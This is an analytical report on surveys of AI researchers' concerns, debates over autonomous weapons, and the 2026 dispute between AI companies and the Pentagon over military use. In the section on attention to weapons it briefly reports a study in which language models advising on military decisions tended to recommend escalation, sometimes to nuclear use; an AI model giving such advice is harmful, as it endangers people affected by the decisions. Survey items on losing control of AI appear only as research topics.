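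Field found that the people who knew least about safety concepts were the least worried, and suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. Only 15 percent of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 percent of the others. But the familiar group had only about 25 people, probably including most of the ten or so safety researchers in the sample. Field had recruited these researchers largely through a safety fellowship, and they know the terms because they were worried enough to make safety their job.

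Field's own experiment also counts against the explanation. Respondents read a short passage, either one of three warnings about advanced technology, including Russell's argument, or a news article that didn't mention existential risk. None of the passages changed their opinions much. Reading a few paragraphs is not the same as knowing the literature, but if ignorance were the main obstacle, the warnings would probably have had more effect.

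The survey also shows that agreeing with a statement about risk commits a respondent to little. 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 and published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but even that survey came before much of the recent growth in safety research. The number of published safety papers is now several times what it was in 2023, and we can't tell from the 2023 answers whether the researchers who asked for more safety research would consider that enough.

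## The University College London survey of what worries AI researchers

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Existential risk came up in about 3 percent of the answers and jobs in 7 percent, according to *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The AI Impacts survey let respondents say they were worried about as many dangers as they liked, so the UCL survey is more direct evidence of which problems researchers name first, though it is easy to read too much into the 3 percent.

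The team invited 99,516 people with papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. Of these, 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. The published response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started, but the analysed responses come from only 4.3 percent of those invited. The 2023 AI Impacts survey had a response rate of 15 percent.

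With this many respondents, the margin of error on the figure for existential risk is only about 0.6 percentage points. Self-selection is a bigger problem, because O'Donovan and colleagues assume that people interested in the survey's questions were more likely to reply. According to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the results, the survey was about researchers' values, their visions of AI's future and the public's role in it. Those topics may have attracted people who already think a lot about AI's effects on society. More than three quarters of respondents worked in universities, so the results are also weaker evidence about the companies that build the most capable systems.

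### How the team sorted the answers

The open question got 3,718 answers. Karanam explains in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the team tried automated sorting but captured more of the issues by hand. The team gave each answer up to three of 50 codes, or topic labels. Karanam, the main coder, spent a summer reading the answers.

The table gives the eight most common topics, followed by the five that come closest to a fear of losing control of AI.

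| Topic | What it covers | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Deliberate harm by criminals or members of the public | 10.6% |
| Misuse | Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading content | 8.8% |
| Jobs | AI replacing workers or reducing employment | 7.1% |
| Public understanding | Non-experts misunderstanding AI | 5.4% |
| General effects on society | Changes to relationships, norms and social structures | 5.2% |
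| Hype | Exaggerated claims about AI | 5.1% |
| Bias | Unfair results from AI systems | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | Whether AI follows human values and stays under control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | Superintelligent or sentient systems | 2.0% |
| Safety | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | Loss of human agency or meaning | 1.0% |

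The percentages for all 50 codes add up to about 137, so the average answer got about 1.37 codes, and between 18 and 37 percent of answers must have had more than one. The question asked for one thing, but many people mentioned several, or mentioned one that fitted several codes.

The most common topic accounts for barely a tenth of the answers, so 3.4 percent is not as small as it sounds. Only 1.4 percent of people wrote that nothing about AI worried them.

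Karanam acknowledges that the sorting involved subjective judgement, and the line between the two biggest topics shows this. The team's sample answer for misuse, "Its a powerful tool which can be misused in the wrong hands", sounds more like deliberate harm, which has its own code.

### How many researchers fear losing control of AI?

The 3 percent figure is too low because the team split this fear among several codes. They coded an answer about "rogue AI taking over" as existential risk but not one about the "eventual disempowerment of humans", even though a permanent loss of human control is an existential risk by the usual definition.

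The last five topics in the table add up to 12.0 percent. At most that share of answers mentions any of them, because an answer that mentions two is counted twice. The share could be as low as 4.0 percent if every answer that mentions one of the less common topics also mentions alignment and control.

The true share is probably nearer the maximum, because some other codes overlap little. O'Donovan and colleagues found that nearly 25 percent of answers had at least one of the codes for malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use, whose individual shares add up to 26.8 percent. With the same overlap, the five safety topics would cover about 11 percent of answers. But these topics may overlap more, since extinction and loss of control are closely related. Some of the answers also hardly count as fears, such as the sample answer for advanced AI, "I think the most interesting one is AGI"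 (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most tasks).

Combining codes also changes the ranking. Karanam emphasises that existential risk did not make the top ten, but this is partly because the team used so many narrow codes. If all five safety topics were grouped together, fear of losing control could rank above malicious use. But grouping would raise other worries too. Misinformation, manipulation, low-quality AI content and the difficulty of telling AI from people add up to as much as 12.5 percent. Losing control of AI was therefore a minority worry, but possibly about as common as misinformation in this wider sense.

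The share of people worried about AI safety in the narrow sense, which includes catastrophic misuse, could be higher than even 12 percent. Few of the people who wrote about misuse described a specific use, according to Karanam. Someone afraid of phone scams and someone afraid of terrorists with an engineered virus might both have written "bad actors".

About 4 percent of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2024 were about narrow safety, and the share of researchers who named a safety worry was at least similar. But the researchers who named the worry may be largely different people from those who wrote the papers.

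### Weapons and military funding

None of the 50 codes is for weapons. The team put an answer about "bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations" under malicious use, although the code's description mentions only criminals and the public. Other answers about weapons could be under misuse, geopolitics or the lack of human oversight, so readers can't tell from the published table how many researchers worry most about autonomous weapons.

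The number of people who wrote about killer robots may well be small. The team created a code for the lack of public participation in AI governance, which came up in only 0.1 percent of answers, or about four. It would probably have created one for killer robots too if dozens of people had mentioned them. But the team may have counted weapons as a type of malicious use. A search of the answers for words such as "weapon" and "drone" would give a better estimate.

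The survey also asked how governments should change their funding for different areas of AI. Respondents clearly favoured healthcare and education, and were much less enthusiastic about military AI. This is only indirect evidence of concern about weapons, because military AI also includes logistics and translation, and a researcher might think hospitals need the money more. Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked about weapons directly in a 2019 survey, reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and respondents overwhelmingly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons.

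### Companies, universities and belief in AGI

Researchers at companies and universities had similar worries. At companies, 9 percent named jobs and 7 percent named hype, compared with 7 percent and 4 percent at universities. Almost nobody at a company named the environment, while 2 percent of university researchers did. About 3 percent of each group named existential risk, though people at companies were more likely to think the public worries too much about AI. Working in industry doesn't seem to make researchers more afraid of extinction, but most companies that employ AI researchers are far from building the most advanced models.

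Beliefs about AGI made more difference to the answers. Of all respondents, 51 percent agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24 percent disagreed. Those who agreed were more likely to name existential risk or alignment (5 percent, compared with 1 percent of those who disagreed) and much less likely to name hype (2 percent, compared with 10 percent).

Researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than others to name existential risk, and also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. But the same people didn't necessarily hold both views, and only about one in 20 of this group named existential risk. The team didn't define AGI or ask when it would arrive, so someone who expected it in 2027 and someone who expected it in 2200 could give the same answer.

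### What comes to mind first and what matters

An open question about one worry measures salience, or what comes to mind first, which can be very different from what people judge to be important. In the same survey, 77 percent of respondents listed misinformation and fake news among their concerns, 65 percent the use of personal data without consent, and 59 percent cybercrime, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). When they had to name one worry in their own words, only 8.8 percent mentioned misinformation and 4.0 percent privacy.

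In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, more than half of those asked about human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power put the chance at 5 percent or more. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the 3.4 percent that nearly all AI researchers dismiss existential risk, just as it would be wrong to conclude from the 8.8 percent that nine in ten don't care about misinformation.

Most respondents to Field's survey wanted technical researchers to be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 42 percent agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about". People who held both views would probably have told the UCL team about a worry other than AGI.

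The concerns that researchers think of first also depend on the news. The UCL survey ran during a British general election and an American presidential campaign, and the sample answer for misinformation is about fake videos that influence how people vote.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) got results much closer to UCL's list of concerns when it surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research. Respondents most often chose misinformation as a pressing ethical challenge (75 percent), followed by privacy (59 percent) and responsibility (49 percent). They also cited a lack of resources for AI ethics research (58 percent), a rare direct measure of whether researchers consider such work neglected.

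But AAAI's 475 respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, and most seem to have skipped ethics and safety. Nearly all the percentages for that topic match whole numbers of people out of 160, so probably only about a third of respondents answered. AAAI reports that 67.5 percent of them found the topic relevant or very relevant to their own research, which would be 108 people, or 23 percent of all respondents. Those who skipped the topic may also have found it relevant, but people tend to choose questions about their own work.

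Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell, who led the report's chapter on ethics and safety, write that AI-driven cybercrime and autonomous weapons "require immediate attention". Weapons are not among the three leading challenges AAAI reports from its survey.

*Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) reports a survey of researchers at American institutions who had published AI papers. It was conducted in March and April 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The 2,352 respondents, 8 percent of those invited, rated how likely AI was to have various effects, from 1 for "not at all likely" to 7 for "certain". These ratings measure perceived likelihood, which is different from salience or importance. The risks rated most likely on average were that AI would give some people too much power (5.2) and that it would displace workers (5.0). In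 a 2020 survey, the American public rated both at 5.1.

Jobs therefore seem more prominent in Bao's survey than in UCL's, where only 7.1 percent named them. But a researcher can be sure that AI will displace workers and still think the benefits are worth it. Bao's respondents were much more optimistic than the public about the benefits, rating the chance that AI would strengthen the American economy at 5.2, against the public's 3.7. The largest group, 41 percent, expected both high risks and high benefits. Bao and two colleagues give different group sizes in a 2025 journal article, so the 41 percent figure depends on the analysis.

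Bao didn't ask about extinction or weapons. The survey ran soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when the use of AI in the war was in the news, but its only items on security were about benefits of AI: increasing national security and helping to fight terrorism.

Bao did ask what respondents worked on, and 16 percent listed the ethics and societal impacts of AI as a subfield. This is twice the share who named jobs in the UCL survey and more than four times the share who named existential risk. But respondents could choose several subfields, and a survey about AI's social effects may have attracted people who study them.

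### Do researchers see AI as a normal technology?

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that AI researchers' views are much more "normal" than the public debate suggests. They take the word from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who argue that AI is a powerful but normal technology, like electricity, and that people can keep it under control. Karanam similarly writes that researchers tended to see today's AI systems as normal technology.

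The UCL respondents' most common worries were about what people do with AI. 54 percent thought AI had more benefits than risks, and 9 percent thought the opposite. In the AAAI survey, 76 percent thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. In the same survey, 70 percent opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place.

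But half of the UCL respondents considered AGI inevitable, and a machine that could do most of what people can do would not seem like a normal technology to most people. The Decoder also reports that 82 percent of respondents in the AAAI survey wanted public control of any AGI that private companies develop, which few people want for ordinary software. Fearing the misuse of AI doesn't imply seeing it as ordinary either, since people who worry about terrorists getting nuclear material don't think of it as a normal technology.

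The answers support the narrower conclusion that researchers' first worry is usually what people will do with AI, not what AI might do by itself. O'Donovan and colleagues go further and recommend that policymakers and researchers work on risks that are already of clear concern "rather than speculating on future potential risks". This doesn't follow from the survey. The number of people who name a danger first is a poor guide to how bad it would be, and if few researchers are thinking about a serious danger, that could be a reason to give it more attention.

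The answers are also nearly two and a half years old. As Tech Brew noted, they predate the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and AI has improved very quickly since then. More researchers may now think AGI is inevitable, but that alone would only modestly raise the share who name existential risk. If everyone surveyed in 2024 had been as likely to name it as those who thought AGI was inevitable, the share would have been about 5 percent instead of 3.4 percent. The larger uncertainty is whether researchers who thought AGI was inevitable but distant became more worried when it started to look close.

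## Autonomous weapons: what researchers say and what they study

In autumn 2019, 58 percent of the AI researchers who answered a survey question about lethal autonomous weapons strongly opposed other researchers working on them. Only 6 percent strongly opposed work on military logistics. Most AI researchers evidently object to these weapons, but we can't infer from this how many study ways to limit them, since a researcher can refuse to build a weapon and simply work on something else.

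### The 2019 survey

The figures come from *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by Baobao Zhang and five colleagues. They contacted 3,030 researchers who had papers at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 (17 percent) answered at least part of the survey between 16 September and 13 October 2019.

Zhang and colleagues described lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can target and fire on their own once a person has activated them. They asked whether respondents supported or opposed researchers in their own country developing such weapons for its military. They asked the same about surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and about algorithms for storing and transporting military supplies. Each respondent saw two of the three questions.

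| | Lethal autonomous weapons | Surveillance | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly oppose | 58% | 20% | 6% |
| Somewhat oppose | 16% | 21% | 8% |
| Neither | 14% | 26% | 36% |
| Somewhat or strongly support | 7% | 28% | 44% |
| Don't know or no answer | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| People asked | 306 | 289 | 281 |

With 306 people, the margin of error on the 58 percent is between five and six points, so there is little doubt that it reflects a majority. Including people who were more mildly opposed, 74 percent were against.

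AI researchers' distrust of the military may be part of the explanation. Those working in the United States gave the American military an average of 0.73 on a trust scale from 0 to 3, less than half the public's 1.56. But distrust can't be the whole explanation, because three times as many respondents supported military logistics work as opposed it.

The survey over-represents academics, but this hardly affects the results on weapons. On a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support), academics averaged −1.31 and company researchers −1.29. Answers differed more by where people had taken their first degree, averaging −1.46 for Europe, −1.24 for the United States and −0.89 for China, though the Chinese group had only 41 people.

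Zhang and colleagues then asked the opponents what they would do if their own organisation decided to research autonomous weapons. Three quarters said they would avoid working on the project, 69 percent would raise it with a superior, 61 percent would sign a petition and 42 percent would resign or threaten to. Fewer than 1 percent would do nothing. Those who would resign or threaten to make up 31 percent of everyone asked about weapons, compared with 11 percent for surveillance and 2 percent for logistics.

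It is easy to read too much into the 31 percent figure, because threatening to resign is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, and most respondents had no reason to expect to face the choice. Some Google employees had recently faced a similar choice. In 2018, more than 3,000 signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used computer vision to support military operations, and Google decided not to renew its contract. In the survey, 59 percent of respondents supported that decision and 9 percent opposed it.

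All these answers predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Both armies have since used drones with varying degrees of autonomy, and some researchers may now feel differently about weapons that a country uses to defend itself. The letters that AI company staff wrote during the 2026 Pentagon dispute are more recent, but they show only the signers' views.

### Opposition and priority

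In the same survey, 68 percent of the 284 people asked wanted AI safety research to have higher priority. Zhang and colleagues defined safety research as work that makes AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and more likely to do what the operator intends. An autonomous weapon that killed only the people its operator intended to kill would count as safe under this definition. Someone could therefore want far more safety research in this sense without wanting any research on the problem of autonomous weapons.

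Fifty-nine percent of respondents agreed that research institutions should review potentially harmful work before publishing it, and a third disagreed. The review would be a discussion of at least an hour that included the lead and senior authors and could end in a decision to hold something back. This might be the only time a researcher writing about drone navigation had to think about military uses. Eighty-four percent of respondents thought researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22 percent thought they must always share the trained model.

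Zhang and colleagues also asked respondents to rate, from 0 to 3, how important it was for companies and governments to manage particular issues carefully over the next ten years. Each person rated five of 13 issues. Treaties to prevent the misuse of lethal autonomous weapons averaged 2.47, tied for sixth with stopping the spread of fake and harmful content. Fairness in criminal justice came first, with 2.59. Making AI systems safe and aligned with human values averaged 2.35, and supporting people who lose their jobs to automation averaged 2.27.

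Only about 160 people rated each issue, so the small gaps between neighbouring issues mean little. Nearly three quarters of the researchers asked about building autonomous weapons opposed it, but researchers rated the weapons as only one important policy problem among many. The American public had rated them slightly higher in 2018, in third place. The word "treaties" may have lowered the researchers' rating, since someone can fear these weapons without expecting a treaty to help.

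### The 2015 letter and the 2018 pledge

AI researchers had already taken public positions on these weapons, mostly through the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. Signers of the institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) warned that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They argued that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, need no expensive or rare materials, so armies could mass-produce them cheaply, and terrorists and dictators would soon get them too. The signers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". They wrote that most AI researchers had no interest in building such weapons, but made no promises about their own work.

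An early copy of the letter from Stop Killer Robots (2015), a coalition that campaigns for a ban, shows 20,171 signatures, including 2,981 from AI and robotics researchers. The total has since grown to 34,378.

The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) commits its signers not to help develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, and not to support others who do. The Future of Life Institute (2018) announced it that July with the signatures of 2,400 individuals and more than 160 companies and organisations, including Google DeepMind and its co-founder Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The pledge now has 5,218 signatures, about 15 percent as many as the letter. People may be slower to sign something that commits them to act, or the letter may have circulated more widely.

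The pledge is easy for most signers to keep, since someone who works on translation or protein folding can sign it without changing their work. Neither document calls for researchers to study how governments could limit the weapons or check that others have kept to an agreement.

### An argument from inside the field

Some AI researchers have published on autonomous weapons. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) published *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* at ICML. They think these weapons would make the world more dangerous, even assuming that they follow basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than conventional warfare does. Most arguments against autonomous weapons instead concern the risk that they will kill the wrong people.

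Their first reason is that an attacker using machines would lose fewer soldiers. A government that invaded a weaker country would therefore face less opposition at home. The weaker country could no longer deter an invasion by threatening heavy casualties, and might turn to terrorism or assassination instead. Between two strong countries, small clashes would become easier to start, and some could grow into major wars.

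Better engineering would make this worse, because an army with more capable weapons has to risk fewer soldiers. In most safety research, a more reliable system is less dangerous, but a perfectly reliable weapon would do the most to make it easier to go to war, so technical safety work alone can't solve the problem.

Their other main worry is that if armies come to depend on AI, governments may treat the whole field as a military secret and restrict visas, publications and chips. Simmons-Edler and colleagues think this would greatly harm research and hardly slow the weapons, because the algorithms are already public and the hardware is modest. The V-Bat, a drone that can fly in autonomous swarms, needs a chip capable of 100 trillion operations per second, while American export controls at the time started at 4,800 trillion. They also recall Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist whom the United States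 expelled early in the Cold War and who went on to lead China's rocket programme.

They object to calls by several leading researchers for strict controls or security clearances in parts of machine learning, so they disagree with some of the people who worry most about advanced AI. More attention to autonomous weapons would not necessarily increase support for the policies that many AI safety researchers want.

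Simmons-Edler and colleagues would prefer that nobody had developed autonomous weapons, but they don't ask for a complete ban. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues explained in slides for the conference that governments tend to ban weapons that are inhumane and not very effective, and that autonomous weapons are not inherently either. They recommend that armies use such weapons only alongside human soldiers, that governments agree on levels of autonomy, and that journalists and independent observers get access to the places where armies use the weapons. They think universities need not refuse military funding but should oversee it as carefully as they oversee industry funding.

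One objection is that if an aggressive country built fully autonomous forces that only similar forces could stop, other countries might need their own as a deterrent. Simmons-Edler and colleagues concede this, but reply that such a situation is far from certain and that their concerns would apply even if the weapons were necessary.

### Does the subject get little attention?

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also say that autonomous weapons have received "comparatively little attention of late" next to the risks of superintelligent AI. They offer no count of papers or people to support this.

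The claim is plausible for AI researchers but much less so for scholars in general. Much of the work they cite on the ethics and effects of these weapons comes from journals of military ethics, strategy and international relations. One exception is a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, which found that language models giving military advice tended to recommend escalation, sometimes including the use of nuclear weapons. Autonomous weapons may thus illustrate Karnofsky's point that a field can be crowded in one way and empty in another.

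The surveys and paper counts in earlier sections don't establish how much attention AI researchers give to autonomous weapons. The University College London team had no separate category for weapons when it sorted researchers' worries. Counts of safety papers are also poorly suited to the question, because a paper on how drones make war more likely could be classed as safety, ethics or neither. Some of the field's agendas omit weapons, but an agenda is a poor measure of what people work on.

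Papers on autonomous weapons would be hard to count because a search for "drone" or "swarm" would mostly find research on making drones fly better, some of which an army could use. Measuring attention to autonomous weapons as a problem would require picking out the papers on how to limit or control them.

### Refusing to build a weapon and studying how to limit it

Research on limiting autonomous weapons includes questions that AI researchers are well placed to answer. One is how a commander can know what a weapon will do in conditions that its training data didn't cover. Another is how meaningful an operator's approval is when they have a few seconds to approve a target that a machine has chosen. Simmons-Edler and colleagues complain that "human-in-the-loop", the usual phrase for human control, now includes a person who presses a button with little idea of what the system is doing or why.

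Opposition to the weapons doesn't necessarily lead people to this research and could even keep them away from it. Suppose a researcher finds a way for a drone to tell soldiers from civilians more accurately. The method might save civilians, but it might also make armies more willing to use the drone. Working on it could count as supporting the weapon's development, and the pledge makes no exception for work meant to reduce harm, so a cautious signer might avoid the subject. Nobody seems to have asked researchers whether they avoid it for this reason, and Zhang and colleagues asked only about developing the weapons.

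People can also contribute to weapons without meaning to. According to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, Russia's Lancet drone tracks its targets with an ordinary Nvidia computing module, and the methods that guide warehouse robots and self-driving cars can guide weapons too. A researcher who publishes a better way for drones to avoid trees may have kept the pledge as she understands it and still have helped an arms manufacturer. Refusing to work on weapons limits the direct help an army gets from the most talented opponents, but it can't stop weapons makers from using their published results.

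### Do autonomous weapons belong among the main AI risks?

Many people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI have been sceptical about working on autonomous weapons. Kyle Bogosian argued in *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons* that effective altruists should not put effort into a ban. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute replied to this kind of scepticism in a 2020 EA Forum post, *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*. The post led to a long exchange with a commenter who had previously written sceptical posts.

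Aguirre gives three main reasons for concern. The most vivid is that small drones that hunt people could become weapons of mass destruction, by which he means weapons that let one person kill a great many others without an army. He supposes such a drone might cost $100. If half fail and delivery doubles the cost, each death would cost $400, and killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million. The drones might fit in a shipping container. A nuclear bomb on a major city could kill a similar number, but nuclear weapons cost billions to develop.

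The commenter thought such an attack would be much smaller. Drones at that price could fly only about 100 metres, and most people at any moment are indoors or in a vehicle. The attack would be noisy, people would warn each other, and the drones would soon run out of power. Only a state could obtain hundreds of thousands of them. Three years after the institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about such drones, nobody seemed to be developing them publicly.

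Aguirre answered that the commenter assumed attacks would improve little and defences would be good everywhere. He agreed that terrorists were not the main danger, and worried more about smaller states that could buy the weapons. He also pointed to Turkey's Kargu drones as evidence that companies were developing similar weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues later cited a review that found at least 24 models of loitering munition in 16 countries. These drones circle until they find a target and then crash into it, and several models can apparently pursue individual people. But loitering munitions are not nearly as cheap or numerous as Aguirre's argument requires.

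The argument is weaker still if the worry is extinction. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* lists several conditions for autonomous weapons to become a global catastrophic risk, including drones that cost less than $1 each, defences that lag behind, and armies that want swarms able to kill civilians. It concludes that drone swarms alone are unlikely to become an existential risk. The price matters because, by Aguirre's arithmetic, enough drones to kill eight billion people would cost $3.2 trillion at $100 each, but $32 billion at $1 each.

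### The risk of a larger war

Aguirre's argument about escalation carries more weight, because it doesn't require the drones themselves to kill millions. Suppose that N soldiers would die in a war between human armies, that a nuclear war would kill M people, and that the chance of the first leading to the second is P₁. Replacing the soldiers with machines saves N lives but raises the chance of nuclear war to P₂. The machines then cost lives overall if

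(P₂ − P₁) × M > N

Because a nuclear war could kill so many people, even a small increase in the chance of one could outweigh the lives of all the soldiers saved by autonomous weapons. Aguirre cites estimates of 0.5 to 20 percent for the chance of a nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades, and puts the deaths at one to seven billion. If autonomous weapons raised that chance by a tenth of its current value, expected deaths would rise by roughly 500,000 to 150 million.

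The commenter made a similar estimate of the lives autonomous weapons could save. About 87,000 people a year were dying in wars that involved states. If automation prevented a quarter of those deaths, it would save about 650,000 lives in 30 years. At the commenter's own middle values, a 10 percent chance of nuclear war and four billion deaths, a relative increase of less than 0.2 percent in the chance of nuclear war would cancel this benefit. But at the bottom of Aguirre's range, even a relative increase of 10 percent would add only 500,000 expected deaths, slightly fewer than the weapons would prevent.

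The commenter accepted that nuclear escalation mattered more than the direct effects, and mainly disputed how much the weapons would increase it. The commenter argued that leaders may feel less pressure to retaliate if fewer people die in the first clash. Aguirre expects the opposite. Commanders want predictable weapons, but an enemy can exploit a predictable weapon, so Aguirre expects armies to make weapons that are harder to predict. When these fight each other, they may react faster than anyone can intervene.

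Both mechanisms are plausible and could operate together, making a typical clash less likely to escalate while a few run out of control. There could also be more clashes, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue. Neither Aguirre nor the commenter had data on the size of any of these effects. The commenter also asked how weapons so likely to cause escalation could seem safe to the leaders who use them. This could happen if leaders see clearly how many soldiers they will save but badly underestimate the chance of a wider war.

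Another commenter was more troubled by what such weapons could do inside a country. An autocrat normally needs soldiers willing to fire on a crowd, and machines would remove that need. The commenter thought that if this helped a totalitarian government last indefinitely and spread across the world, it could itself be an existential catastrophe. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also warn that machines that replace soldiers could threaten representative government. People who worry about small groups using AI to seize power therefore have a reason to care about autonomous weapons, even if the weapons don't make war more likely.

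### Practice for harder agreements

Aguirre's remaining reason is that controlling autonomous weapons would be practice for controlling artificial general intelligence. Both involve rivalry between governments, secrecy, and systems that are dangerous at first because they work badly and later because they work well. AI researchers also largely agree about weapons. When the Future of Life Institute polled leading researchers on a set of AI principles, the principle against an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons got the most support.

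The commenter doubted that the lessons would carry over, and asked what anyone had learned from the landmine ban treaty about controlling advanced AI. Aguirre thought the Biological Weapons Convention was a better comparison. The commenter also expected agreements on civilian technology to be easier, since arms manufacturers and national security interests would resist limits on weapons. Aguirre answered that governments would learn little from an easy agreement, because the difficult part is getting rival armies to accept limits on something they want.

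If so, a failure to agree on autonomous weapons would also be evidence of how hard it is to limit advanced AI. The United Nations talks on these weapons have taken years and still haven't settled whether the result will be legally binding. Governments trying to agree on limits to advanced AI could expect at least as much trouble, and stronger commercial opposition.

In 2020 Aguirre called autonomous weapons a relatively neglected subject because few organisations were very active on it. Aguirre also considers the objection that these weapons are "somebody else's problem". Diplomats are already negotiating and campaigners have worked on the issue for more than a decade, so one more AI researcher may seem unlikely to change the result. A researcher who joined as another campaigner might add little, but negotiators also need people who can explain what a system will do in conditions its designers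 never tested.

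## The 2026 staff letters on military use of AI

In early 2026, nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their companies to refuse to let the military use their AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing people without human oversight. The employees were responding to a demand the Pentagon had already made, whereas the 2019 survey had asked researchers only about a hypothetical case. Both companies later let the military use their models for any lawful purpose, although OpenAI says its contract still rules out both uses.

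### Anthropic's two limits

The dispute began at another company, Anthropic, whose Claude models the US military was already using to analyse intelligence and plan operations. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Its terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

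In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon (now also called the Department of War), told his staff to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new terms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Amodei refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that the Pentagon had threatened to stop using Claude, label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and invoke the Defense Production Act, which can force companies to supply the government. He called the last two threats contradictory, because one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

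Amodei gave a different reason for each limit. He considers mass surveillance of Americans incompatible with democratic values even where it is legal, so a promise to use Claude only lawfully would not have answered his objection. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

On weapons, Amodei objected only to using present AI systems. He wrote that today's leading models are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that the guardrails such weapons need don't exist yet. But he thought these weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and he called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make the technology more reliable, but it had not accepted.

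Someone who opposes all autonomous weapons could therefore welcome Anthropic's refusal but reject its reasoning. Better engineering would remove Anthropic's objection, whereas Simmons-Edler and colleagues think more capable weapons would make wars easier to start. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) reported that Jack Shanahan, a retired general who favours military AI, agreed that no current language model belongs in a fully autonomous lethal weapon. The director of Stop Killer Robots called Anthropic's standards "a bare minimum of responsible conduct".

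Nguyen (2026), in *Defense secretary Pete Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reproduced Hegseth's answer of 27 February, in which he accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and insisted on access for every lawful purpose. Hegseth made the supply chain risk label formal on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic (2026), in *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, said the government had never before publicly applied the label to an American company. But Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, wrote that the label covered only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts, so most of Anthropic's customers could carry on as before.

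### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Hegseth announced the label. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract itself lets the Pentagon use the models for "all lawful purposes" but forbids letting them direct autonomous weapons by themselves wherever a law, a regulation or the Pentagon's own policy says that a person must be in control.

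That clause prohibits nothing where no rule requires human control. OpenAI also relies on technical limits. Its models run only in the cloud, and it argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. The company keeps control of its safety software and has engineers with security clearances working with the government. It also says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so the Pentagon couldn't loosen the limits by changing its policy.

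The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* nevertheless describes the contract as allowing "autonomous kill chains" (a kill chain is the series of steps from choosing a target to attacking it). OpenAI says it is confident that its models cannot power autonomous weapons under the deal. The contract's wording does seem to allow them, and the technical limits may not rule them out completely, because a model in a data centre could choose a target and send the coordinates to a drone that has no language model of its own.

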